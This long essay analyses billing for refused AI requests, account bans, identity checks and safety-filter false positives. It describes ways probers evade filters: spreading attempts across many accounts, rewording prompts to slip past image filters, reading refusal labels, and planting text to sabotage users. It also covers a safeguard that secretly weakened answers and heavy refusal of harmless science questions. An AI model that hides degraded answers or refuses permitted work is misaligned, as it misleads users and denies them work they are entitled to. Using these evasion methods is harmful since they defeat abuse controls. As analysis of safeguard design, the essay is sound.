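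The idea that losing accounts is an attacker's main obstacle is older than today's chatbots. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) studied image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by making many tiny changes to a picture and checking the label each time. Their system stores each user's recent pictures and measures how far each new one is from the stored pictures most similar to it. If the average distance is too small, the system flags the user as a likely attacker and the provider can close the account. They judged the defence by how many accounts an attacker would lose before succeeding.

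A provider that looks for this pattern can act long before an account has 50 refusals, which lowers n. But *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in the method. An attacker can evade checks on individual accounts by using several, and some harmless users also send long runs of similar pictures, such as stills from a security camera. Text services would have the second problem with a business that sends thousands of requests based on one template.

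Clymer and colleagues would measure a ban by the hours it adds to an attack. In their proposed test, the developer tells the people hired to attack its filter when they would have lost an account, and adds a penalty to their recorded time. Really banning them would leave them less time to look for bypasses. A second team sets the penalty by finding out how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. If that took three hours, the 40 accounts in the $20 example would take a prober 120 hours, worth $3,600 at $30 an hour, which is much more than the $800.

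F/n can also overstate the cost. If flags expire, a prober can stop at 49 flags, switch to another account and return to the first one later. The prober still has to buy about 40 accounts, but can reuse them for the next filter.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic enforce bans

If an organisation keeps sending high-risk requests to GPT-5 after a warning, OpenAI usually waits seven days before cutting off its access. A prober making 286 attempts a day could make 2,000 before the cutoff, and one might succeed.

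Many of OpenAI's customers are companies with their own users, and a single user who probes the filter could cause the company to lose access. OpenAI therefore recommends that developers attach a safety identifier to each request, a code that stands for one user, such as a scrambled version of their email address. When OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it blocks that identifier from its models, and it says it can't currently reverse such a block. The developer has to stop the user from returning with a new account. If violations continue, the whole organisation can still lose access.

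For cybersecurity, the loss of access is temporary. OpenAI may suspend an entire organisation that doesn't send identifiers. If the organisation does send them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Customers who think OpenAI has made a mistake can ask support to restore access before the seven days are up.

A company that earns $10,000 a day from a product built on one of these models would lose $70,000 in sales during a seven-day suspension. At SpaceXSI's fee, 1,000 blocked requests would cost it $50. The threat of suspension therefore gives the company a far stronger reason to watch its users than the fee does.

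Anthropic introduced a similar system, called user profiles, on October 20, 2026, less than four weeks after it resumed billing for some refusals. A platform can register each of its end customers and identify which one each request is for. According to its release notes, Anthropic can then restrict or ban that customer instead of the whole platform. A day later, Anthropic added fields that show platforms which of their customers it has restricted or banned.

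Anthropic's *User Profiles* explains that a profile can represent either a person or a company to which the platform resells Claude. The platform supplies details such as the customer's country, and Anthropic doesn't verify them, so a banned customer could return under another name unless the platform checks who they are.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is nearly eight times the 1.45 million it had reported for the previous half-year in the page's January edition. The newer total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, so it isn't a measure of probing. It also counts accounts rather than people, so someone who opens a new account after each ban is counted each time.

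Some bans are mistakes. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, or about one for every nine appeals. Those were only 0.4% of all bans, but the share of mistakes could be higher, because most banned users didn't appeal. Wrongly banned users may lose far more than the price of a refused request, and many may open another account.

### A network of 20,000 accounts

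Anthropic's report on distillation describes how little banning a single account can achieve. The three Chinese AI companies reached Claude through resellers that ran large networks of fraudulent accounts on Anthropic's service and on cloud platforms. When Anthropic closed one account, the reseller opened another. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and Anthropic says the network mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers to make the distillation harder to detect.

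If 2,000 probes were spread across 20,000 accounts, only one account in ten would send a probe, so none would build up a record of repeated refusals. Even the 660,000 queries in AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers would come to only 33 per account. Under a cap of 100 attempts a day, one account would need 18 years to send them all, while 20,000 accounts could do it in about eight hours.

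Replacing accounts still costs money. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's report would have cost $480,000 at $20 each, or $24,000 at $1 each. Even the lower figure is more than seven times the $3,200 that charging for 800,000 blocked requests would have added in the earlier example. But the companies bought access from resellers that also served other customers, so the cost of each account was probably spread over many buyers.

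A provider can do much damage to such a network only if it recognises which accounts belong together. Anthropic says that DeepSeek's accounts had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. If such clues let a provider close 1,000 linked accounts at once, a reseller that paid $20 for each loses $20,000. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent accounts used most.

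### What a refusal tells a prober

Anthropic's API gives a subject area for a refusal. This helps an honest developer decide whether to rewrite the prompt or send it to another model, but a prober also learns from it which classifier to work around.

Removing the label would help only a little. AISI's automated attack chooses which prompt variations to keep based only on whether the classifier flagged them, and any visible refusal reveals that. A charge that varies by subject can also reveal part of the label, since a customer charged for one refusal but not another could tell that the two refusals belonged to different groups.

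A provider can hide a block completely by letting the model answer but making the answer worse. The prober then has to judge from the quality of each answer whether the prompt was blocked. If they can recognise a weakened answer 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they would need to send the same prompt 15 times and go with the majority to be right 95% of the time. Testing 2,000 prompts would then take 30,000 requests. At $0.016 for a short answered request on Fable 5.2, that would cost $480, compared with $8 for 2,000 visible refusals in a billed category. The prober would also mistake about 100 blocked prompts for successes, and would have to test those further to find the one that had really worked.

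Hiding a block works less well when the prober can measure the result. Someone who asks for faster code can run it and time it. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after Fable 5's release, thought a well-funded laboratory would take a few hours to recognise the pattern of a hidden limit. Another doubted that anyone who had never seen the model's full-strength answers could easily tell the difference.

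### The dispute over Fable 5

Fable 5's original limit on help with building advanced AI models was a hidden safeguard of this kind. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the methods Anthropic listed in the model's system card, its safety document. They included changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations and retraining a small part of it. Anthropic expected the affected requests to come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

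Anthropic later explained that it had chosen a hidden safeguard because people can probe a visible one, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time to get right. A hidden one, it said, can be narrower, with very few false positives (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). The argument is plausible. If probers can find the edge of a filter, the provider has to block some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, so that slightly reworded dangerous requests don't get through. If nobody can find the edge, the provider can block fewer harmless requests.

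Later events give the argument some support. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that when Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) says the company put robustness and coverage first so that it could launch sooner, and that it will work on precision later. But Anthropic published no false-positive rates for either version of the safeguard, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the change reduced accuracy.

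The critics mainly objected that customers couldn't know when they had received a weakened answer. Customers still paid for it, and researchers worried that they had wasted tokens and money, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, a 500-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer cost 5.5 cents. If Anthropic had openly refused the same prompt before producing any output, the customer would have paid nothing in June and half a cent after September 24. The hidden block therefore cost at least 11 times as much, not counting any time the customer spent working with a poor answer.

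Hidden blocks also make mistakes harder to correct. In the past, users complained about false positives and Anthropic improved its classifiers in response. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that a hidden safeguard stops this, because users can't report a block they don't know about. The company would know less about its mistakes and have less reason to fix them, and it could widen the safeguard without anyone noticing. One commenter on the essay said that, after the reversal, Fable openly switched them to Opus 4.8 while they were checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The answer was good enough that they wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice.

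The uncertainty also affected people whose requests Anthropic never flagged. The essay describes safety researchers who couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard and were very reluctant to use Fable 5. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he couldn't trust the model in his own field. A weakened answer does much wider harm than a refusal if it makes people doubt every answer on a subject.

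Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the release and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", but it kept the restriction itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company cited its terms of service and national security, including the risk that foreign adversaries could use Claude to improve their chips. Lambert praised the quick change but said it didn't fully restore trust.

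The essay also raises a question that Anthropic's argument doesn't answer. If hidden safeguards resist probing better, why not use them for cybersecurity and biology, where the dangers seem greater? One reason may be that they can harm honest users. A security team that asks for the flaws in its own software and gets a deliberately weak answer might conclude that the software is safe. After a visible refusal, the team would at least know to look elsewhere.

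Providers can withhold some information without misleading honest customers. Chen and colleagues suggest waiting for a random number of further queries before banning an attacker, so that the attacker can't tell which query gave them away. An AI service that did this would still show every refusal and would hide only its rule for closing accounts. The prober would get a few extra attempts but find it harder to work out how many flags lead to a ban.

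### Identity checks and trusted access

Replacing a banned account is much harder if the provider checks who is opening the new one. Anthropic's identity check requires a government-issued photo ID, and the company can still ban the account afterwards. A prober can buy a new phone number for a few dollars but has only one legal identity, so after a ban they need a forged document or someone else's help to return.

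Requiring such a check from everyone would put off many ordinary customers. Anthropic and OpenAI instead use verification to decide who can have fewer restrictions. Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities and price as Fable 5.2, but Anthropic offers it only to organisations that have passed one of its verification programmes, such as the one for cybersecurity. Anthropic also announced a programme for vetted biology users in June, when it released the first version, Mythos 5.

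OpenAI's programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, has two levels. Approval for the first, Daybreak Blue, covers only the named person or service, organisation, project and model. The second, Daybreak Red, needs separate approval. Before customers can send requests to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model, they must also list the internet addresses they will use, which makes a stolen key much less useful. Since November 5, Anthropic has let all API customers set up a similar list if they choose.

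These programmes can also make a block by the ordinary filter a more reliable sign of probing. Suppose the filter blocks 200 probes and 1,000 legitimate requests a day. If the specialists behind 600 of the mistaken blocks move to a verified service, probes rise from 17% to 33% of the blocks that remain. The provider can then ban accounts after fewer flags with less risk to honest customers.

An intruder who takes over a verified account faces fewer blocks than an ordinary prober. The programmes also leave out some people with good reasons to ask. OpenAI limits its biology access to researchers at approved organisations, and companies can't extend their cybersecurity access to customers. An independent researcher still has to use the ordinary biology filter, where repeated refusals can count against the account.

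## What do charges for blocked requests do to honest users?

On Claude, that researcher also pays for each biology refusal, as does anyone else whose harmless question the filter blocks by mistake. Honest users' share of the charges for blocked requests depends mainly on how rare abuse is and how often the filter is wrong.

Suppose a provider receives a million requests, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are abusive. Its filter catches 95% of the abusive requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore blocks 950 abusive requests and 9,990 harmless ones. If the provider charges the same fee for every blocked request, honest users pay 91% of the charges.

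In general, if q is the share of requests that are abusive, d the share of those that the filter catches, and f the false-positive rate, honest users pay

f(1 − q) / (f(1 − q) + dq)

| False-positive rate | Harmless requests blocked | Abusive requests blocked | Honest users' share of the charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 950 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 950 | 51% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 950 | 34% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 950 | 10% |

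The third row uses the refusal rate Anthropic gave for its newer weapons filter. Even if the filter caught all 1,000 abusive requests, the 91% would fall by less than half a percentage point.

These shares assume a flat fee. If providers charge by the token instead, honest users can pay a much larger share, because their prompts may be longer than a prober's. If the average harmless prompt has 10,000 tokens and the average abusive one has 500, a block on Fable 5.2 costs 8 cents for the harmless prompt and 0.4 cents for the abusive one. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, honest users would then receive 10% of the blocks but pay 68% of the charges.

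The charges are small when spread over all users. If every prompt had 500 tokens, the 9,990 mistakes in the first row would cost honest users a total of $40 per million requests at Anthropic's price, or $500 at SpaceXSI's fee. But a filter's mistakes fall disproportionately on people whose work resembles the content it is meant to block.

### How often filters block harmless requests

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. If the figure was exactly 5%, sessions averaged 20 requests and each block was independent of the others, the safeguards blocked about 0.26% of requests. With the same rates of abuse and detection as before, about 63% of those blocks would be mistakes. The true rate per request was probably higher, because someone working on biology is likely to get several blocks in one session.

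Independent testers recorded far more refusals, partly because their tests contain much more science than ordinary traffic. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects their results. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks. Vals AI, another tester, reported that it refused nearly every question on biology and cybersecurity.

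Vals AI also scored Fable 5 in two ways on a set of graduate-level science questions routinely used to test other models. The score was 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 56% when refusals counted as failures. Fable 5 must therefore have refused at least 37% of the questions.

An unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows how much the false-positive rate varied by subject. The tester sent 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam for AI models, to Fable 5 in separate requests. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

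| Subject | Questions Fable 5 blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall rate of 36% doesn't apply to ordinary traffic, because the tester chose the subjects, and 15 questions is a small sample. Still, the biology result is hard to explain by chance. If the true rate had been 80%, all 15 questions would have been blocked less than 4% of the time. The zeros are weaker evidence, because even with no blocks in 45 questions, the true rate could have been several per cent.

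Anthropic has since made these filters more lenient. *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the 85% cut in biology blocks applies to elementary biology and medical questions, while requests about life-sciences research still go to an Opus model. It also reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of that drop came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. According to the model's system card, its safeguards still trigger more often than those on Opus 5. These figures are all relative, so customers can't use them to work out how many harmless requests the filters block today.

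Some of the remaining mistakes are intentional. In its August post on biology, Anthropic says its classifier blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin. Honest users can also face more of these blocks after someone else bypasses a filter. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic said a reported bypass had given access only to routine defensive security work. It trained a new classifier to block that behaviour anyway.

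Ordinary models refuse harmless work too. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening genetic designs for danger, tested several models on 200 biological sequences, half harmless and half stand-ins for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37 of the 100 harmless sequences and 57 of the 100 stand-ins. Opus 4.8 refused 18 harmless sequences and 71 stand-ins, and Haiku 4.5 refused none of either. If one sequence in 1,000 were a toxin, as might be true of real laboratory work, more than 99% of Sonnet 5's refusals would be of harmless sequences.

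### What a customer loses besides money

A customer who sets up fallback usually gets an answer from a weaker model after a block. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, but the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that involved fallback to Opus 4.8. Some of that gap may come from differences between the two groups of tasks. Anthropic's automatic fallback stays on the second model for about an hour, so a single mistaken block can also affect later requests that the filter would have allowed.

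Fallback also fails when the second model has reached its rate limit, and Anthropic then returns the original refusal. A customer who expects many refusals therefore has to reserve enough capacity on both models.

A customer without fallback gets no answer to a blocked request. The MMLU tester's blocked requests appeared as errors in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the tester warns that one such error can halt a larger job shared by several agents.

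### Would free blocks make refusals less frustrating?

No published experiment appears to have varied how much users are charged for a refusal. Participants in studies of how people react to refusals weren't paying, so those studies can show how much frustration refusals cause without a charge.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, recruited 480 people in the United States and collected 3,840 ratings. In each of eight short chatbot exchanges, participants read a question and a motive for asking it. A request for classic jokes, for example, might be for a coffee-table book or for jokes that could be turned against a group of people. Participants then rated one of five ready-made replies on seven-point scales. The replies were a full answer, a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of related help, and "partial compliance", a deliberately vague answer with nothing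 specific enough to act on.

Participants liked the full answer best, whatever their assigned motive. Flat refusals did worst, especially on helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. Partial compliance lowered these ratings less than half as much as flat refusals did, and the other two kinds of refusal fell in between.

That result is less useful to a provider than it looks, because the participants were playing a role in a single exchange and had no work that depended on the answer. Giving a vague answer without disclosing that it is a refusal is also close to Fable 5's original hidden limit on AI-development help, which caused an outcry when people learned about it. As with that limit, the provider would charge a paying customer more for a vague answer than for an open refusal.

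Explaining refusals makes users more satisfied, but mainly when refusals are rare. In the experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), adding an explanation to infrequent refusals raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Satisfaction with explained refusals was lower when refusals were frequent. Even when explanations helped, participants were on average slightly less satisfied with their replies overall than people who saw no refusals. A biologist who is blocked every day therefore has less to gain from an explanation than a customer who is blocked once a year, and is charged far more often.

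Some people mind the insult of a refusal more than the missing answer. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study of people who discuss their mental health with chatbots, describes users who felt misjudged, insulted or watched after a refusal. One had been talking about how alcohol affects people as they age, and the chatbot treated it as a request for medical advice. Participants wanted a chance to explain what they meant. A refund wouldn't give them that, and a service that charges for blocks could charge them again each time they tried to explain.

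The launch of Fable 5 is a rough test of what free blocks achieve, because Anthropic had stopped billing API customers for early refusals a week earlier. Complaints began within hours. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos Safeguards Stoke Fears of a ‘Permanent Underclass’* quotes a developer who called the model "completely unusable right now" because of its safeguards. Gizmodo also reported that users were still losing tokens when Fable 5 blocked harmless prompts. Under the June rule, early refusals on the API should have been free. Subscribers, who have a usage allowance instead of a bill for each request, may have lost some of it to blocks or to Opus 4.8's replacement answers. But the heavy user Gizmodo quotes was complaining about how quickly Fable 5 used up the allowance on ordinary work.

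### What people do after a block

After a disappointing answer, some people keep using a chatbot but give it simpler tasks. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot study of real conversations with chatbots, found that users who got a poor answer could give up, switch tools or keep trying. One stopped because continuing "was too much work". Another went back to simple tasks that ChatGPT could do well. A provider that counted only departing customers would miss this loss. The study covered poor answers of every kind, and perhaps few or none were safety refusals.

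There is also some evidence that users switch models. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safety interventions. His company benefits when customers spread their work across models. Axios published this on September 1, when early refusals had been free on the API for three months. If his account is right, making those refusals free didn't stop these customers from wanting to rely less on Claude.

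### Rewording or probing?

Honest users who retry after a block usually change the prompt first, as probers do. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer wanted pictures of a goth-themed TV aerobics show. The filter blocked the finished images as sexual, although the prompt specified that they shouldn't be. Having an AI rewrite the prompt didn't help. Another user added the word "surrealistic" to the original prompt and got the pictures. A third user got a different image past the filter by specifying modern summer clothes and a happy expression.

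The developers asked for nothing obviously forbidden, and according to the thread, ChatGPT produced the picture from the same text that the API had blocked. But their behavior is filter probing if you look only at the series of requests, because they kept the same goal, changed the wording after each block and shared a trick that worked.

Users also often reword requests when nothing has gone wrong. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) analyses the logs of an AI assistant for creative work. People using its chat reworded their requests 44.4% of the time, compared with 33.1% for people searching a gallery of designs. Most of the chat users who did so had seen a result and wanted to change it, for example to make it bluer. A system that looked for runs of similar prompts would flag many of them.

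The number of attempts is more informative. Suppose that each block in the first example comes from a different person, and that 40% of the honest users and all of the abusive ones reword their prompt at least once. Of the roughly 4,900 people who do so, 81% are honest. If 1% of the honest users and half of the abusive ones make ten or more attempts, only 17% of the people who make that many are honest. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a charge that starts with the first refusal is poorly targeted, because it applies when honest users and probers are hardest to tell apart.

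Behavior after a successful request could also help distinguish honest users from probers. An honest user who gets the image they wanted will probably stop, while a prober is likely to try the same trick on other requests. Token-based billing can't take account of either pattern.

Rewording a prompt doesn't help if the wording didn't cause the block. The developer who made the 1940s scene with Google's Veo gives more detail in *Veo 3.1 audio-safety false positives*. Removing a crowd of tired families from the prompt made no difference, and Google's message gave no specific reason. A similar scene, with people visible through a window, worked the first time. The developer suspected that the composition of the shot had triggered the block, but couldn't check. The developer normally needed five clips a day, so losing three of the ten daily requests left little room for further mistakes.

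### Paying for text that someone else wrote

Many API customers are developers whose own users write the prompts. In *Credits charged for pre-compute moderation blocks?*, the user who lost Sora credits to immediate blocks warned other developers that their costs could quickly get out of hand if an app's users flood it with prompts that break the rules.

If an app charges each user $10 a month, 200 blocked requests from one user at SpaceXSI's fee would cost the developer that user's entire subscription. At Anthropic's price for a 500-token prompt, it would take 2,500 blocked requests. But apps typically add their own instructions to what the user types. If those instructions bring every request to 5,000 tokens, an uncached block on Fable 5.2 costs 4 cents, and 250 blocks would cost the developer the full $10.

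The charge gives developers, like MailChannels' customers, a reason to find and remove abusive users, but it also encourages them to avoid whole subjects. A tutoring service could stop paying for biology refusals by rejecting every question about viruses before it reached Claude. Its students would lose answers Claude would have given, and Anthropic's figures wouldn't include those rejections.

Sometimes neither the developer nor the user wrote the text that triggers a block. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the publisher of The Batch, the checks on Opus 5 also cover files, memory, search results and tools. An agent can therefore trigger a refusal because of something it read.

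In an extreme example, a Claude Code user reported typing only "hi" in a project whose history contained a line naming OpenClaw, a separate program for running AI agents. The session ended immediately, and the user's allowance for it went to 100% used. Another user who tried this kept the allowance but got an error about having run out of extra usage, and others couldn't reproduce the problem. The cause was probably a faulty check for subscribers running OpenClaw on a flat-rate plan, not a safety block. But people discussing the fault realised that anyone could put such a line in a public project to sabotage Claude users who opened it.

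The same could happen if a provider charged for requests blocked by its safety filter. A planted sentence that triggered a biology refusal in an uncached 150,000-token conversation would cost the customer $1.20 on Fable 5.2.

### Refunds, appeals and free allowances

Anthropic's documentation doesn't explain how to recover the charge for a mistaken refusal. If a request blocked as reasoning extraction still fails after rewording, Anthropic tells the developer to contact support with the request's ID. That might get the fault corrected, but the page doesn't mention a refund. Anthropic says in its help pages that API credit purchases are non-refundable and that the credits expire after a year. Fallback credit, the nearest thing to a refund, doesn't cover the charge for the refusal itself.

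OpenAI also invites customers, in its image error messages, to report mistakes with a request ID. The developer of the aerobics pictures refused, expecting a support bot to throw the report into "a feedback rubbish bin". Even with prompt and sympathetic support, most appeals wouldn't be worth the trouble. If writing an appeal takes two minutes and the customer's time is worth $30 an hour, the appeal costs $1 of that time, which is 250 times Anthropic's charge for a short prompt. Appeals make more sense when an 80-cent refusal keeps recurring or the customer's account is at risk.

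A provider could make refunds automatic instead. Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days by default, partly to help it find false positives. Whenever it released a more accurate classifier, it could run the new version over recent blocked prompts and refund those that now pass. Probers could learn from refunds for individual prompts, so a single monthly credit would be safer. Automatic refunds wouldn't help customers whose data Anthropic doesn't keep, or anyone whose harmless prompts still fall within the new classifier's safety margin.

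With a free allowance, the provider doesn't have to judge individual requests. It could waive the charge for each account's first 20 blocks a month, or for blocks up to 2% of the account's requests. The table compares these two allowances for four invented customers.

| Customer | Requests per month | Blocks | Blocks charged if 20 are free | Blocks charged if 2% of requests are free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
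| Ordinary developer (1% blocked) | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Large business (1% blocked) | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 9,980 | 0 |
| Biology specialist (35% blocked) | 1,000 | 350 | 330 | 330 |
| Prober (all but one blocked) | 2,000 | 1,999 | 1,979 | 1,959 |

Either allowance would protect the ordinary developer almost completely. If blocks are independent, a developer who averages 10 a month will get more than 20 in only about one month in 600. The percentage allowance works better for the large business. The prober would still pay for nearly every blocked request.

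Probers can get around both kinds of allowance. An allowance of 20 blocks per account gives 2,000 free attempts to someone with 100 accounts. Under a percentage allowance, a prober can earn free blocks by sending harmless requests. At 2%, each free block takes 49 of them. On Fable 5.2, 49 requests with 10 tokens of input and one of output would cost about 0.6 cents, more than the 0.4-cent charge they would avoid. On Grok 4.7, they would cost only about 0.13 cents and avoid a 5-cent fee. A percentage allowance is therefore much easier to exploit when blocked requests incur a flat fee than when they are charged by the token.

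The biology specialist gets little from either allowance. A larger one would help, but a prober could also get it by claiming to be a biologist, unless the provider checked the claim. Anthropic doesn't charge for early cybersecurity refusals, which in effect gives an unlimited allowance to both security specialists and anyone probing that filter.

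## Do billing rules push providers to filter more or less?

Anthropic earns nothing from refusing a cybersecurity request when its filter stops the request before any output, but it does earn something from refusing a biology request. This gives it a financial reason to block more biology requests, but honest customers who are annoyed by the blocks may take their business elsewhere. The net incentive depends on how much the provider gains from a block and how much goodwill it loses.

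### The provider's choice

A provider that answers a request earns a margin m, the price minus the computing cost. It also risks a loss H from lawsuits, fines or lost business if the request turns out to be harmful, which happens with probability q. On average it makes m − qH.

If the provider blocks the request, it earns b, the charge for the block minus the cost of the work. With probability 1 − q it has refused an honest user, which costs it k in lost goodwill, so on average it makes b − (1 − q)k. Blocking is the better choice when

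b − (1 − q)k > m − qH

Moving the terms with q to one side gives

q > (m + k − b) / (H + k)

The right-hand side is the provider's best threshold if its classifier's risk scores are accurate probabilities. The table shows this threshold for five cases with H at $10. All dollar values are illustrative.

| Case | Margin m | Income from a block b | Goodwill lost k | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
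| Blocks are free | $0.02 | $0 | $0.05 | 0.70% |
| A block earns as much as an answer | $0.02 | $0.02 | $0.05 | 0.50% |
| A block earns $0.05 | $0.02 | $0.05 | $0.05 | 0.20% |
| A block earns $0.05 and customers resent the charge | $0.02 | $0.05 | $0.15 | 1.18% |
| Flat subscription | −$0.01 | $0 | $0.05 | 0.40% |

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a provider with a threshold of 0.70% blocks only requests at least seven times as likely to be harmful as the average one. At 0.20%, it blocks any request at least twice as likely. Charging therefore leads to a much stricter filter, as long as goodwill stays the same.

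When a block earns as much as an answer, m and b cancel out, and the threshold depends only on harm and goodwill. If blocks are free, the provider gets paid only when it answers, which gives it a reason to answer borderline requests. A charge equal to the usual margin removes that reason, and a larger one gives the provider a reason to block.

The fourth row shows that a small extra loss of goodwill can reverse the result. A $0.05 charge makes the filter stricter only if it costs the provider less than about $0.05 in extra goodwill per mistaken block. If a customer is worth $2,000 in future profit, a goodwill loss of $0.05 corresponds to a one in 40,000 chance that a mistaken block drives them away. At $0.15, the chance is three in 40,000. A provider would struggle to measure such a small difference, while the income from the charge shows up in its accounts at once, so it could easily overestimate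 how profitable charging is.

The formula also treats q as fixed, although the charge might deter some probers. If it drove half of them away, a borderline request would be about half as likely to be harmful. A provider that blocks requests with more than a 0.20% chance of being harmful would then answer a request whose chance had fallen from 0.30% to 0.15%. A charge that deterred abuse could therefore reduce the number of honest users whose requests are blocked.

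### When a block earns more than an answer

Anthropic's actual charges are more complicated because a blocked request often goes to a second model, which the customer also pays for. The next table shows Anthropic's revenue from three uncached requests to Fable 5.2, assuming the customer has set up fallback to an Opus model and both answers are the same length.

| Prompt and answer | Fable 5.2 answers | Free refusal, then Opus answers | Billed refusal, then Opus answers |
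|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 300 tokens | $0.016 | $0.010 | $0.014 |
| 3,000 and 1,000 tokens | $0.064 | $0.040 | $0.064 |
| 100,000 and 1,000 tokens | $0.84 | $0.525 | $1.325 |

For a request with I million input tokens and O million output tokens, Anthropic takes in 8I + 40O dollars if Fable answers. If Fable refuses and Opus answers, Anthropic takes in 5I + 25O dollars, plus another 8I if it bills for the refusal. In the billed categories, a block therefore brings in more revenue than a Fable answer when I is greater than 3O, meaning the prompt is more than three times as long as the answer. This is common when a customer attaches documents or runs an agent. If the refusal is free, a block always brings in 37.5% less.

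Anthropic may have to spend some of the extra revenue from a block on processing the prompt twice. If half of its revenue from each model were profit, it would make about 24 cents more by blocking the 100,000-token request than by answering it. It would then be better off answering a completely harmless request only if a mistaken block lost it more than 24 cents' worth of goodwill. The loss may well be larger, since the customer has paid $1.325 for a weaker model's answer instead of $0.84 for an answer from the model they asked for.

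Fallback can also make a filter stricter when refusals are free. The provider still earns money from the second model, and the customer is less annoyed because they get an answer. In the illustrative case with free blocks, if the provider earned $0.0125 from the second model and the goodwill loss fell from $0.05 to $0.02, the best threshold would drop from 0.70% to 0.27%.

SpaceXSI's violation fee gives a stronger incentive to block short requests. SpaceXSI earns $0.0028 when Grok 4.7 answers a 500-token prompt with 300 tokens, and $0.05, about 18 times as much, when it catches a violation before generation. If half of the $0.0028 were profit and a mistaken block cost $0.05 in goodwill, SpaceXSI would gain by blocking a request with a one in 7,000 chance of being harmful. If a mistaken block cost less than about $0.049 in goodwill, SpaceXSI would gain by blocking every short request. No provider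 could do that for long without losing its customers, so goodwill is the main limit on this incentive.

Billing by the token can also affect how a provider refuses. A provider that charges nothing for an error but bills for ordinary text earns more if its model writes the refusal, and more still if the model first generates hundreds of hidden thinking tokens. A developer reported that Google had switched from free blocks to written refusals, though Google may have had reasons other than revenue. A written refusal can include an explanation or a safer alternative, and the model may judge an ambiguous request better than a small classifier does.

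### Flat subscriptions

Under a flat monthly fee, an extra request brings in no revenue, but the provider still pays for the computing time to answer it, so m is negative in the last row of the first table. The provider saves a cent on each request it blocks, so its best threshold is 0.40% even though it doesn't charge for blocks.

Lost goodwill can also cancel this out. If a mistaken refusal cost the provider 8 cents instead of 5, its best threshold would return to 0.70%. Eight cents may be reasonable, because subscribers can cancel at the end of the month and the provider then loses their whole fee.

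Social media platforms face a similar choice. *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022) models a platform that moderates posts purely for profit. In the model, removing extreme posts drives away some users and attracts others who prefer milder content. The most profitable policy depends on whether the platform earns its money from advertising or subscriptions.

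That trade-off applies only partly to AI services. People on a social network see each other's posts, so moderation improves the product for everyone who dislikes extreme content. Most AI answers are private, so a customer gains little directly when the provider blocks someone else's request. The theory fits better when an AI system posts its output publicly, as Grok does on the social network X.

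### Does charging reduce the reward for a better filter?

In the model from an earlier version of Liu and colleagues' paper, *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (2021), better moderation technology always benefits a platform funded by subscriptions but doesn't necessarily benefit one funded by advertising. How a company earns its money can therefore affect how much it invests in accuracy.

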